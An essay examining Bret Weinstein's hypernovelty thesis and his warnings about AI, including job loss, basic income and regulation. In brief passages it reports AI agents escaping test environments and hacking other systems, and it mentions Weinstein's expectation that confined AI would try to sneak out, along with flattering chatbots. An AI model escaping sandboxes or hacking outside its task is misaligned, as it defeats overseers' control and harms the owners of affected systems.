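# Bret Weinstein on AI and hypernovelty

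## What Weinstein and Heying mean by hypernovelty

The evolutionary biologists Bret Weinstein and Heather Heying use "hypernovelty" to mean change so fast that even humans, who are unusually good at adapting, cannot keep up. They described the idea in a popular book in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and Weinstein has since treated artificial intelligence (AI) as its latest wave. The underlying claim is about how people learn to live in new surroundings, and most of the evidence for and against it has little to do with computers.

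Weinstein has a doctorate in biology from the University of Michigan and taught for fifteen years at Evergreen State College, a public college in Olympia, Washington. His wife, Heying, taught there too. Students and staff of colour traditionally spent one day a year off campus, the "Day of Absence", but in 2017 the organisers wanted white people to stay away instead. Weinstein objected on a campus email list, and also opposed a proposal that every new hire come with an equity justification. Duke Law's *Bret Weinstein, Evergreen State College* describes the protests that followed, in which students confronted him and took over the administration building. The couple sought $3.85 million from the college for failing to protect its staff. It settled for $500,000 without admitting liability, and both resigned. On the website for their book, *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century*, they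 now call themselves "professors in exile". Weinstein started the DarkHorse podcast in 2019 and usually hosts it with Heying. During the pandemic he promoted ivermectin, a drug against parasites, as near-perfect protection from Covid-19, and warned about the vaccines. No good evidence supports the ivermectin claim, and the episode affected how reviewers received the book.

Weinstein and Heying define hypernovelty in their book's introduction, in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes at the start of his review, *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists*. They write that humans are well equipped for change, but the rate of change is now so high that "our brains, bodies, and social systems are perpetually out of sync". They add that the strain of living this way is turning people into adults who cannot fend for themselves. Many biologists think that human bodies lag behind the modern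 world, and by including "social systems", Weinstein and Heying add that human culture now lags as well.

### Niche switching and the long childhood

In biology, a niche is the way of making a living that a species is adapted to. A woodpecker has one niche, which its beak reflects, but humans have lived by hunting seals, herding goats, growing rice and selling insurance, all with much the same body. The book summarizes this as "The human niche is niche switching." In a 2021 interview with the website Thought Economics, Weinstein compared it to writing new software while leaving the hardware nearly unchanged. The software is culture, meaning inherited knowledge and customs. Language makes this switching possible because it lets people share abstract ideas precisely, so a group discussing a problem can reach answers that none of its members would have found alone.

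The book pairs culture with what it calls consciousness. Culture is the set of shared habits that lets people act efficiently while their surroundings stay the same, and consciousness is the ingenuity they fall back on when those habits stop working. Kling compares the pair to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. A population that moves into a new niche relies first on consciousness, then turns what it learns into culture. Weinstein holds that most of the work of adapting has shifted from genes to culture, but that genes remain indirectly in control because culture serves their interests.

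On Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, Weinstein described how such a switch plays out over generations. The first people in a new place improvise, and their descendants refine the solution. For example, a band of inland hunters who reach a coast might pull shellfish off the rocks and sometimes poison themselves. Their great-grandchildren know which months are dangerous, how to read the tide and how to build a boat, but probably not who worked any of it out.

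Human children take a very long time to grow up, and on Weinstein's account they spend that time learning about the world they will live in as adults by absorbing the one around them. The book says that adults provide "a road map to the environment" in which their children are growing up, so long as market forces do not get in the way. It also says that becoming an adult partly means learning where the system's weaknesses are and how to take advantage of them, a passage that Koppelman (2021) quotes with some distaste in a review for the Portland newspaper *Willamette Week*.

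All of this depends on the world changing slowly enough that what a child learns at ten is still useful at thirty. Weinstein argues that the process fails once people no longer grow up in the world they will live in as adults. They reach adulthood trained for conditions that no longer exist, and their parents don't know the new ones either. Everyone is then like a first-generation immigrant for life, improvising solutions that become outdated before anyone can refine them.

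### How it differs from evolutionary mismatch

Biologists already use the term "evolutionary mismatch" for the harm that follows when a trait shaped by one environment meets a different one. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) gives the example of the sweet tooth, which served people well when food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit, but serves them badly in a supermarket. Adaptive traits usually take thousands of generations to evolve, while surroundings can change much faster, and the resulting delay is called adaptive lag. This thinking entered medicine in the early 1990s, after Randolph Nesse and George Williams published "The Dawn of Darwinian Medicine". *The Evolutionary Misfit* (2025) lists processed food, sitting, surroundings with few microbes, and artificial light at night as commonly suspected causes of modern chronic disease.

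A single change can cause ordinary mismatch. If cheap sugar had arrived within a decade and nothing else had changed for the next thousand years, the craving for it would still have done damage. But a society could have developed customs to contain the craving, such as eating sweets only on feast days, long before genetic evolution weakened it. Weinstein and Heying's claim about hypernovelty is that this cultural defence is failing because the next change arrives before the customs have formed.

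Weinstein's example of the older kind of novelty is the death of President Kennedy. He told Thought Economics that Americans grieved as though for a relative because television had regularly brought a stranger into their living rooms. In that case, a single new technology was acting on minds that evolved before it existed. He says hypernovelty came later, as such novelties built up in layers.

The book does not always separate hypernovelty from mismatch. The publisher's synopsis of *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century* blames a modern world out of step with "our ancient brains and bodies" and observes that people who evolved to live in clans no longer know their neighbours' names. The Publishers Weekly review, which calls the book an "ambitious pop-sci manifesto", picks out junk food and casual sex. These are examples of mismatch, and the claims about them would be just as true,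 or just as doubtful, in a society that had stopped changing in 1990.

### What the evidence supports

The nearest thing to scientific backing is a long review in *Biological Reviews*, *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (Longman and Shaw, 2025). Longman and Shaw conclude that the rate of environmental change "may be outpacing human adaptive capacity", which is close to Weinstein's language. They do not expect to find the answer in genetic data, because only eight or nine generations have passed since the Industrial Revolution began, and three since industrial growth took off in the mid-twentieth century. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, one of the strongest recent cases of human genetic adaptation, took thousands of years to become widespread. They instead examine whether industrial surroundings impair fertility, immunity, thinking and physical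 strength, on which survival and reproduction depend. They also examine chronic stress, which wears down all four.

They find signs of harm under every heading, but the quality of the evidence is very mixed. It is strongest for air pollution. One review of 31 studies from the Americas, Asia and Europe found that pollution was consistently linked to poorer cognition, from delayed development in small children to faster decline in old people. The evidence on green space is weaker. A study of 345,143 Dutch residents found more infections where there was less greenery, but a Chinese study found that tuberculosis and malaria rose with greenery while dysentery fell. In some experiments, people did worse on attention tests after a city walk than after a forest walk, but the walks lasted less than an hour. One study of how the compounds trees give off affect immune cells had only twelve participants.

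The most alarming number in Longman and Shaw's review is a 51.6% fall in sperm concentration worldwide between 1973 and 2018. They associate it with rising air pollution, but it is among the hardest of their numbers to interpret, because the trend alone can't establish a cause and the air in many rich countries got cleaner over the same period. To their credit, they present mismatch as a hypothesis to test, say that high-quality, reproducible studies are scarce, and ask for experiments that last days instead of minutes.

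Even if it passed every test, that would not establish hypernovelty, because nearly all of these studies compare one kind of place with another (city with forest, dirty air with clean) rather than fast change with slow. A family that had lived on the same smoky street for five generations would be no better off for the stability. The studies also don't examine whether customs have stopped keeping up with change. *Mind the gap* (2024) presents a questionnaire that scores how mismatched a person's way of life is, which is useful but does not measure hypernovelty either.

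Longman and Shaw mention migration to cities as one natural experiment that would come closer. A woman who grows up in a village and works in Delhi has been trained in one world and lives in another, which is exactly the condition Weinstein describes. Millions of people have done this and coped. Weinstein could fairly answer that Delhi was already full of people who knew how to live there, so newcomers had somebody to copy. If he is right, the trouble should show up where a change is new to everyone at once, and researchers studying hypernovelty would have to look there.

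### Objections

Reviewers mostly attacked the book's science and politics, and spent less time on hypernovelty. Writing in the *Guardian*, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2021) objected to its rule that any complex, resource-intensive and long-lasting trait is probably an adaptation. Biologists have argued for decades over how far such reasoning can go, and Ritchie thought Weinstein and Heying pretended to have settled the matter. He also criticised them for calling fluoridated water "neurotoxic" to children based on one pilot study. He saw the book's whole premise as Edmund Burke's conservatism presented in Darwinian terms.

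Koppelman, a former colleague from Evergreen who reviewed the book with a co-author, was kinder about the biology and found the account of the sustainability crisis compelling. But the review complained that Weinstein and Heying write for people with money and choices, and overlook people whom poverty exposes to risks that make no one tougher. One of Koppelman's corrections is mistaken. Weinstein and Heying write that hardly anyone reproduces in a famine, and Koppelman cites high birth rates among the poor in reply, but poverty is not famine, and births do fall steeply in famines. The book became a bestseller, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt called it "a book of wisdom". Weinstein and Heying do not seem to have answered Ritchie or Koppelman in print.

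Ritchie also used Weinstein and Heying's views on Covid-19 against them, arguing that if respect for old ways leads people to refuse a vaccine, perhaps the old ways deserve less respect. This goes too far as a refutation, since people can misapply a sound principle, but it does expose a gap. The vaccine, the virus and the use of ivermectin to prevent Covid-19 were all new, so people could not use a general wariness of novelty to decide which to fear most.

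Weinstein and Heying have given no unit for novelty and no rate at which ordinary change becomes hypernovelty. It is also unclear which quantity they mean. In the book they refer to the rate of change, while in the Thought Economics interview Weinstein referred to the rate of change of novelty, which taken literally is acceleration. Without a threshold, it is hard to say when hypernovelty began, and the complaint itself is old. Alvin Toffler was warning of "future shock" in 1970. In an extract from Gordon's book *Future Savvy* and Kleiner's introduction to it, Kleiner and Gordon accept that change is speeding up but argue that its impact on human culture has been roughly steady since at least the Industrial Revolution. Someone born in 1880 grew up with horses and lived to see air travel and the atomic bomb. Weinstein and Heying's argument about childhood suggests that one could measure how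 much of what people learn by fifteen is still useful to them at thirty-five, and whether that share has fallen. Until someone produces such a figure, the claim that change has now passed a threshold is an impression.

The biologist Marlene Zuk's *Paleofantasy* is the standard reply to people who want to live as prehistoric humans did. According to Times Higher Education's review, its central point is that humans, like other animals, keep evolving as their environments change. This weakens the idea of ancient bodies in a modern world, which Weinstein and Heying's *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century* invokes in its title and a fair amount of its marketing. It does much less to weaken the hypernovelty argument, which requires only that humans evolve more slowly than their surroundings change. The ability to digest milk in adulthood took thousands of years to spread, which supports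 Weinstein's view. He also told Thought Economics that "we can't go backwards".

People live far longer than they used to, which is awkward for the thesis. Ritchie mentions this in passing as a reason to doubt that modern society is so bad for us. Weinstein and Heying grant that some modern change has been "wildly positive" in the introduction Heying posted on her newsletter, Natural Selections. But both sides give too little attention to the history behind the longer lives. Manchester's population grew sixfold between 1771 and 1831. London grew from about a million people in 1800 to more than 6.5 million in 1900, with cholera outbreaks in 1832 and 1854. Longman and Shaw report that illness and death generally increased in this period and that living standards fell until the early twentieth century, despite economic growth. So for several generations, life did change faster than people could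 adapt, much as the thesis would predict. Then sewers, clean water and public health law caught up, and people came to live much longer even as technology kept changing.

No individual built those sewers, and Kling criticizes the book for picturing each person in "a lonely battle" with the environment. He agrees that people are less self-sufficient than they were. A farmer in 1800 could probably mend nearly anything on the farm, while most of us today are helpless when a computer chip fails. But Kling argues that people deal with their environment through institutions, including markets, so what matters is whether those institutions can adapt. The book treats markets almost entirely as predators, although by its own rule something that uses so many resources and has lasted so long should count as an adaptation. Kling worries more about universities, journalism and politics. His objection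 fits Weinstein's account of niche switching better than the book's alarm does, since on that account humans never adapted alone. A person who cannot fend for himself may belong to a society that is coping quite well, so to show that culture has failed, Weinstein would have to show that its institutions have failed.

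## Why he thinks AI speeds up change, and whether it can be slowed

Weinstein expects AI to be harder to adapt to than earlier inventions for two reasons. People have not yet adapted to the computer, the internet, the smartphone and social media, so they are already behind as AI arrives. He also thinks nobody can predict what AI will do, including the engineers who build it.

### Waves that arrive too close together

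Weinstein gave a personal version of the first reason in December 2025, in Into the Impossible's *The Next Phase of Human Evolution (ft. Bret Weinstein)*. He told the cosmologist Brian Keating that his own childhood in the 1970s and 1980s had not prepared him for the present. Keating replied that Weinstein seemed to be thriving, and that new environments might strengthen people the way a gym does. Weinstein answered that this would be true if the new environment lasted, but that it vanishes once people have grown stronger. He compared himself to someone treading water in the middle of the Pacific, who is still breathing but can't go on indefinitely.

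Dates make the argument easier to check. A girl born in the spring of 2010, as Apple released the iPad and a few months before Instagram launched, was seven when TikTok launched outside China and about ten when the pandemic moved her lessons onto a screen. She was twelve when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fourteen when it released Operator, an AI agent that could use a web browser to run errands. She was sixteen, still two years short of adulthood, when OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to anyone paying $20 a month. These can send email and make purchases on their own initiative, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026).

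Her parents can't help much. If her mother was born in 1980, she was about 27 when the first iPhone appeared, so she couldn't draw on her own childhood when deciding how long a toddler should spend with a smartphone. The grandmother couldn't either. Governments took even longer to respond. Australia barred under-sixteens from social media in December 2025, fifteen years after Instagram launched, so an Australian born in 2010 got only a few months of protection before turning sixteen. A child born in 2020 will be covered until sixteen, but legislators wrote the rule for social media, and that child will also grow up with chatbots.

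This fits Weinstein's account well, since the custom did form, but one wave too late. Still, the dates show only that the waves came close together. Much of what the girl learned from one device carried over to the next, and ChatGPT is far easier to use than a home computer was in 1985 because it takes ordinary English. Weinstein considers that ease a danger. In DarkHorse Podcast's *What AI Will Do to Humanity*, a 2025 conversation with the author Forrest Maready, he says that a large language model (an AI system trained on vast amounts of text) speaks human language natively, so "it has our API". An API is the interface through which one program gives instructions to another, and he means that AI can now act on people through language in the same way.

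### Complex systems and complicated ones

Weinstein's second reason rests on a distinction between complicated and complex systems. He drew it in May 2025 on The Diary Of A CEO, a business podcast, while debating AI agents with the entrepreneurs Amjad Masad and Daniel Priestley (summarised in Video Highlight's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE*). A complicated system, such as a jet engine, may have thousands of parts, but it is deterministic, and someone who studies it long enough can master it. A complex system, such as a rainforest, is unpredictable, and if it is also adaptive, it evolves. Weinstein thinks many technologists mistake AI for a merely complicated system.

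He told Maready that AI is the first truly complex system in computing, and that humanity is therefore standing on an "event horizon". In physics, this is the boundary of a black hole, from beyond which no signal can return. Weinstein uses the term to mean that nobody can see what comes next and there are no experts to defer to.

This is about half right. The overall growth of AI's abilities has been fairly regular. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. So forecasters can roughly predict how capable next year's models will be. They are much worse at predicting what a particular model will do, and on that point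 the evidence favours Weinstein. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

But an unpredictable change could turn out well. Weinstein gets from "unpredictable" to "dangerous" with a precautionary argument he made to Keating on Into the Impossible, that anything outside the range of what our ancestors regularly met is liable to cause some kind of illness, until experience shows otherwise. This is a reasonable starting assumption about bodies, because most random changes to a well-tuned organism do harm if they do anything. Technologies aren't random changes, though, since people invent them for a purpose, try them out and abandon many that disappoint.

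Weinstein's favourite example of a benefit that backfires is birth control, which he says freed women to share in humanity's intellectual work but also "wrecked the logic of civilization". Historians can document the first effect, but the second is his opinion, and the only evidence he offered Maready for it was younger people's attitudes towards having children.

### Is AI a new species?

In the May 2025 debate, Weinstein said "We've created a new species," according to Podcasts Distilled's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* (2025). He expects AI systems to adapt to fill different niches, as animals do. Biologists would want to know what varies, what the next generation inherits and what determines which variants survive.

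AI models vary because developers try many versions during training, discarding most of them, and outsiders adapt the downloadable ones into thousands more. Inheritance works differently than it does in animals. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy them perfectly, so a model doesn't need parents. But laboratories often train a new flagship model largely from scratch, and then only the data, the code and the engineers' experience carry over. A model can also learn from the answers of a rival company's model, so traits can pass between unrelated models. Selection happens when engineers keep the versions that score well and customers pay for the ones they like.

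All this resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild. Weinstein came close to this comparison when he told Maready that Randolph Nesse, a founder of evolutionary medicine, had long ago argued that people should expect AI to turn out like the domestic dog. Weinstein thinks this is too cheerful, but it left him wondering what would make AI as good a partner as a dog. Breeding also carries a risk, because breeders tend to get exactly what they select for. People bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. If users prefer chatbots that flatter them, companies will build those, a danger that Weinstein and Maready discuss at some length. "Species" would become the better word if AI systems began copying themselves and competing for computing power without anyone choosing between them.

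Weinstein was more careful when Keating asked him how AI development mirrors evolution. He doubted that it does, and described AI as a new layer on top of culture, just as culture is a layer on top of genes. People build AI for their own ends, but he pointed out that this doesn't guarantee safety. This view is easier to defend than the idea of AI as a new species, because it is consistent with AI's makers having purposes. It also explains why he expects AI to amplify whatever people are already doing, wise or foolish.

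### The five hazards

Weinstein listed five dangers of AI on the DarkHorse Podcast. A hostile AI might decide to replace humanity, which he considers possible but unlikely. A misaligned AI might carry out an instruction in a way nobody intended. For example, a very powerful system told to eliminate suffering might conclude that it should eliminate every creature capable of suffering. He regards the other three as guaranteed: people will lose the ability to establish what is true, AI will take nearly everyone's job, and it will strengthen bad people more than good ones, since morals limit what good people will do with it.

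The dangers that depend on hypernovelty would shrink if the same AI spread over two hundred years instead of twenty. A hostile or misaligned system would still be as dangerous. Engineers could use the extra time to find a solution, but the danger comes from the system's goals, not from a mismatch between the world people grew up in and the one they live in. The loss of shared truth does depend on speed, because a society with two centuries to adapt could probably develop customs for deciding which recordings to trust. Job loss depends on it only partly. Slow automation lets each generation train for different work, but if AI eventually does all the work, slowing down only postpones the problem.

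Bad people's advantage also depends partly on how fast things change. Weinstein says they gain it when competition has no well-designed structure. Laws, courts and police provide such a structure, but they take years to adjust to a new kind of crime.

So hypernovelty supports, at most, Weinstein's claims about the three hazards he calls guaranteed. The two hazards that could most directly cause extinction need separate arguments about how AI systems acquire goals. Someone could accept those arguments and still reject everything he says about childhood and culture.

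Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about whether AI will destroy humanity, has criticised Weinstein's analysis as ad hoc. He was responding to a 2024 Diary of a CEO interview in which, according to Summify's summary, Weinstein's worries ranged from unintended consequences to malicious actors and a weaker grip on reality. The criticism has some merit, since even Weinstein's list of five threats has changed. In Podcasts Distilled's summary of the May 2025 debate, the fifth threat is that AI will speed up demographic processes that lead to large conflicts, and empowered criminals are included under economic disruption. When he later spoke to Maready, Weinstein listed the criminals as a separate threat and left out the demographic one. A list derived from a single theory would probably change less, although each item could still be correct.

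Weinstein's claim that nobody can see past the event horizon is also hard to reconcile with his certainty that three catastrophes lie beyond it. He could say that he foresees the general direction but not the details. He talks this way about pornography that AI tailors to each child, saying he can't predict what it will do, only that it will be a disaster. That position would be reasonable if he gave probabilities, but calling the catastrophes "guaranteed" fits poorly with the epistemic humility he recommends.

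He told Maready that AI has very probably shortened the time humanity has left, but has also improved its chances of surviving other threats. He thinks the hazards are more likely to prevail, though the "seeds of our short-term salvation" could lie in the same tool. He would like a wise AI that understands that its own well-being depends on ours. In an essay he dates to 2015, he proposed raising AI systems much as parents raise children, in a closed environment where they learn to be partners, and releasing only those that succeed. He expects some to try to sneak out.

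### How quickly the effects arrive

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. If they are right, Weinstein overlooks a limit on how fast AI can change society, because the institutions that need time to adapt also decide how fast to adopt it.

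There is good evidence for this brake. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Maready told Weinstein that inertia already protects many jobs that AI could do, because nobody wants to sack someone who has worked there for twenty years, but he doubted that this would last.

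But technology doesn't reach people only through organizations. More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them needed no one's permission. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive said that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). A fifteen-year-old with a phone can start using AI without waiting for an organization to adopt it. Since Weinstein's argument is mainly about growing up, this kind of adoption matters more to it than how quickly insurance companies reorganize.

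Criminals can also use AI without waiting for committees. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is roughly what Weinstein predicts in his fifth hazard. But the centre also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that resilience is the most neglected defence.

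Weinstein has himself underestimated the speed of progress. He told Maready that AI was superb at climbing a hill it was already on, but would be poor for "quite some time" at "heresy", the kind of thinking that abandons an accepted idea to look for a better one. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that in October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply very large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts believed possible. That looks a good deal like heresy, and it came the year after Weinstein spoke. His forecast was wrong, but the error supports his larger argument that AI speeds up change.

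### Whether anyone can slow it down

According to Video Highlight, one speaker in the May 2025 debate suggested that society could choose to slow technological change, so that the world people grow up in would match the one they live in as adults. The summary doesn't name the speaker, but the argument is plainly Weinstein's. Seven months later, on Into the Impossible, he told Keating that people could talk about protecting themselves and regulating, but "none of it matters", because they had opened Pandora's box and it couldn't be stopped.

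The two remarks are compatible if slowing down would be wise but nobody will manage it. Weinstein gave Maready a reason to think nobody will when they discussed AI copies of people that outlive them. Even if 99.999% of people refused to make one, he said, the few who went ahead would open the box for everyone. That may be true, but it concerns whether a technology ever gets made, and hypernovelty is about how fast change comes. A law that delayed a technology by ten years would not prevent it, but on Weinstein's theory the delay would be valuable because people need that time to work out customs and teach their children. Shapira also faults Weinstein for dismissing regulation too quickly, and I think this criticism is correct by Weinstein's own standards.

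Regulation can affect the pace, at least where developers need scarce equipment. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Companies can also hold models back. OpenAI shelved one planned for October 2026 after it did badly in alignment tests, Reuters reported, and released a later model in November. This is close to Weinstein's rule that nothing should leave the closed environment until it passes. Models whose weights are already public are more like Pandora's box, since nobody can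 recall every copy.

Instead of regulation, Weinstein offered Keating the hope that some people would prepare themselves and keep their heads above water while others drown. He wondered who the "new Amish" would be. He had once wanted to open *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century* with a chapter asking whether the Amish are right, and he told Maready that they are right about runaway progress but stepped off at an arbitrary point. But Amish communities still decide about technologies one at a time, and many accept some that their grandparents did not have, so their example is more useful than he allows. He also saw a flaw in copying them, because if AI keeps advancing, the people who avoided it may be the least able to cope with the world it creates.

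By late 2026, AI labs were discussing limits themselves. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill, not yet law, to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI.

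These proposals mostly address the hazards that don't depend on hypernovelty. If every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, the existing ones would keep spreading through schools, offices and homes for years, and people would still have to adapt to them. A pause would help by giving people time to adapt before new models arrive. But Weinstein's theory also implies a need for rules about the age at which people first encounter a technology, and Australia's age limit for social media is closer to that than anything the laboratories have proposed.

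## Work, purpose and relationships

Weinstein expects AI to take most people's jobs faster than they can retrain, and he doesn't think an income from the state would replace the purpose they get from work. He also expects machines to take over some of what people now get from friends and partners. Both fears rest on his belief that people need difficulty to grow.

### Jobs that vanish before people can retrain

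In the 2024 Diary of a CEO interview, *The Professor Banned From Speaking Out*, Weinstein predicted that many jobs would soon become obsolete, with little time to retrain. A year later, on the DarkHorse Podcast, he told Forrest Maready that AI would be able to eliminate "virtually every worker". He included jobs that seem to need a person, such as crawling under a house to fix the plumbing, because humanoid robots could do them.

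The usual reply is that displaced workers have always found other work. Machines took over much of the labour on farms and in factories, and people moved into offices. Maready argued that workers are losing this option, because AI will find the next kind of work as quickly as people do and perform it for almost nothing. Economists would answer with comparative advantage, the principle that people can earn a living at what they do relatively well even if a machine does everything better, as long as the machine's time is scarce. Tyler Cowen relies on this principle in *Human life in a post-AGI world* when he predicts more leisure instead of mass unemployment. The principle gives workers less reassurance if computing becomes so cheap that a machine's time costs less than a person's food.

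Weinstein argued about this on The Diary of a CEO on 12 May 2025 with Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, and the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley. Masad and Priestley both stressed opportunity. Replit lets people build software by describing it in ordinary English, and Masad wants anyone with an idea to be able to start a business that way. Priestley said that people of the past would trade places with us "in a heartbeat". But according to Podcasts Distilled, Masad also made the bluntest forecast about jobs, saying that a routine job is "gone in the next couple of years". Priestley compared today's workers to the horses of 1900, which cars were about to replace. In an email that Pierce (2025) reposted in *In-Depth Discussions About AI*, Priestley placed himself between the other two and warned that people won't have decades to adapt this time. The three men disagreed less about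 the disruption than about how many people could benefit from it.

According to Video Highlight, a speaker in the debate cited the payments company Klarna, whose AI was handling 2.3 million customer chats a month, the work of 700 full-time staff. But in the same month as the debate, Klarna's chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of its service, and the company began recruiting people for customer support again.

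Masad has since said something close to Weinstein's view on retraining. In mid-2026 he told the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, that there would be more jobs overall but that companies would certainly lay people off. He thought it "cruel" to tell someone in their fifties to go back to school. His own career illustrates how retraining can go out of date. He spent about fifteen years making programming easier to learn, while people were telling laid-off miners to learn to code, and he now says that most people don't need to learn it. A miner who retrained as a programmer in 2016 might have used the skill for less than ten years.

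Even before AI, the benefits of retraining faded over time. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman studied Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign competition and applied for government help, including retraining. Applications were assigned to lenient or strict officials more or less by chance, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of the decade their yearly advantage had disappeared. If jobs change faster, the advantage will presumably disappear sooner.

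### What the employment figures show

So far the damage has fallen mostly on people trying to get their first job. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The study found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

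That is about one American job in a hundred, and the trend might have ended anyway. In February, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had dated the decline in the main white-collar industries to late 2022 and listed pandemic overhiring and automation among its causes. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it can hardly have started the decline.

Comparing people who are more and less exposed to AI is a better test. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) used payroll records to show that after late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates with the most exposed degrees were 5 percentage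 points less likely to find work at first and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks the new research strengthens the evidence that AI is hurting graduates' job prospects, but that the technology industry's retreat from overhiring still accounts for some of the decline.

Someone who chose computer science in 2021 spent four years training for a job market that had changed by graduation. Hypernovelty would produce this kind of harm first, though it is far less severe than the elimination of virtually every worker.

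Other figures are less alarming. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations where people used AI most, and the lowest earners lost the most. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, cite McKinsey surveys in which 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% later said that it had. Levanon (2026), the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, listed a shortage of blue-collar workers among the main features of the American economy. Weinstein expects humanoid robots to end that shortage, so his strongest claim has not yet been tested.

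McKinsey's forecast suggests that moving workers into new jobs may be harder than creating those jobs. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million people in declining occupations may have to change jobs, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

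### Whether money can replace work

Universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, is the best-known proposal for a world with too few jobs. Weinstein rejected it on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025 because he thinks income alone can't repair a loss of purpose. His reasoning is clearer in his conversation with Maready, where he called suffering "a key to a meaningful life" and said he sometimes defines wisdom as more or less the same thing as delayed gratification. He said pleasure without accomplishment reminded him of cocaine. On this view, an unconditional payment breaks the link between effort and reward.

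The best direct test of Weinstein's claim that a job provides more than income comes from the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 people to receive paid work, the same weekly amount of money without work, or neither. Work improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than the money did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue temporarily without pay. The participants were in severe poverty and had very little else to do, so the result may not apply to laid-off office workers in the United States, but it strongly supports Weinstein's claim.

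Trials in rich countries have had more mixed results. In Texas and Illinois, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the larger payments led people to work about 1.3 hours a week less, and that they spent most of the extra time on leisure. Recipients' stress and mental health improved at first, but the improvement had faded by the second year. Results were better in Finland, which paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep the money if they found a job. They worked slightly more than the comparison group and rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8. Fewer than a third of them answered the survey, though, so the difference in satisfaction is uncertain.

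Neither trial can settle the matter, because recipients and their neighbours could still look for work. Nobody has run a trial in which the jobs were permanently gone. But even if Weinstein is right about purpose, the results don't support rejecting a basic income, because people who have lost their purpose are worse off if they have also lost their wage.

People may also need less work than he supposes. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019), in *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone*, followed more than 70,000 British adults and found that moving from no paid work to eight hours a week or less was enough to get the mental health benefits of a job, and that longer hours added nothing. If that holds, a society with a fifth of today's work could share it out and keep most of the mental health benefit.

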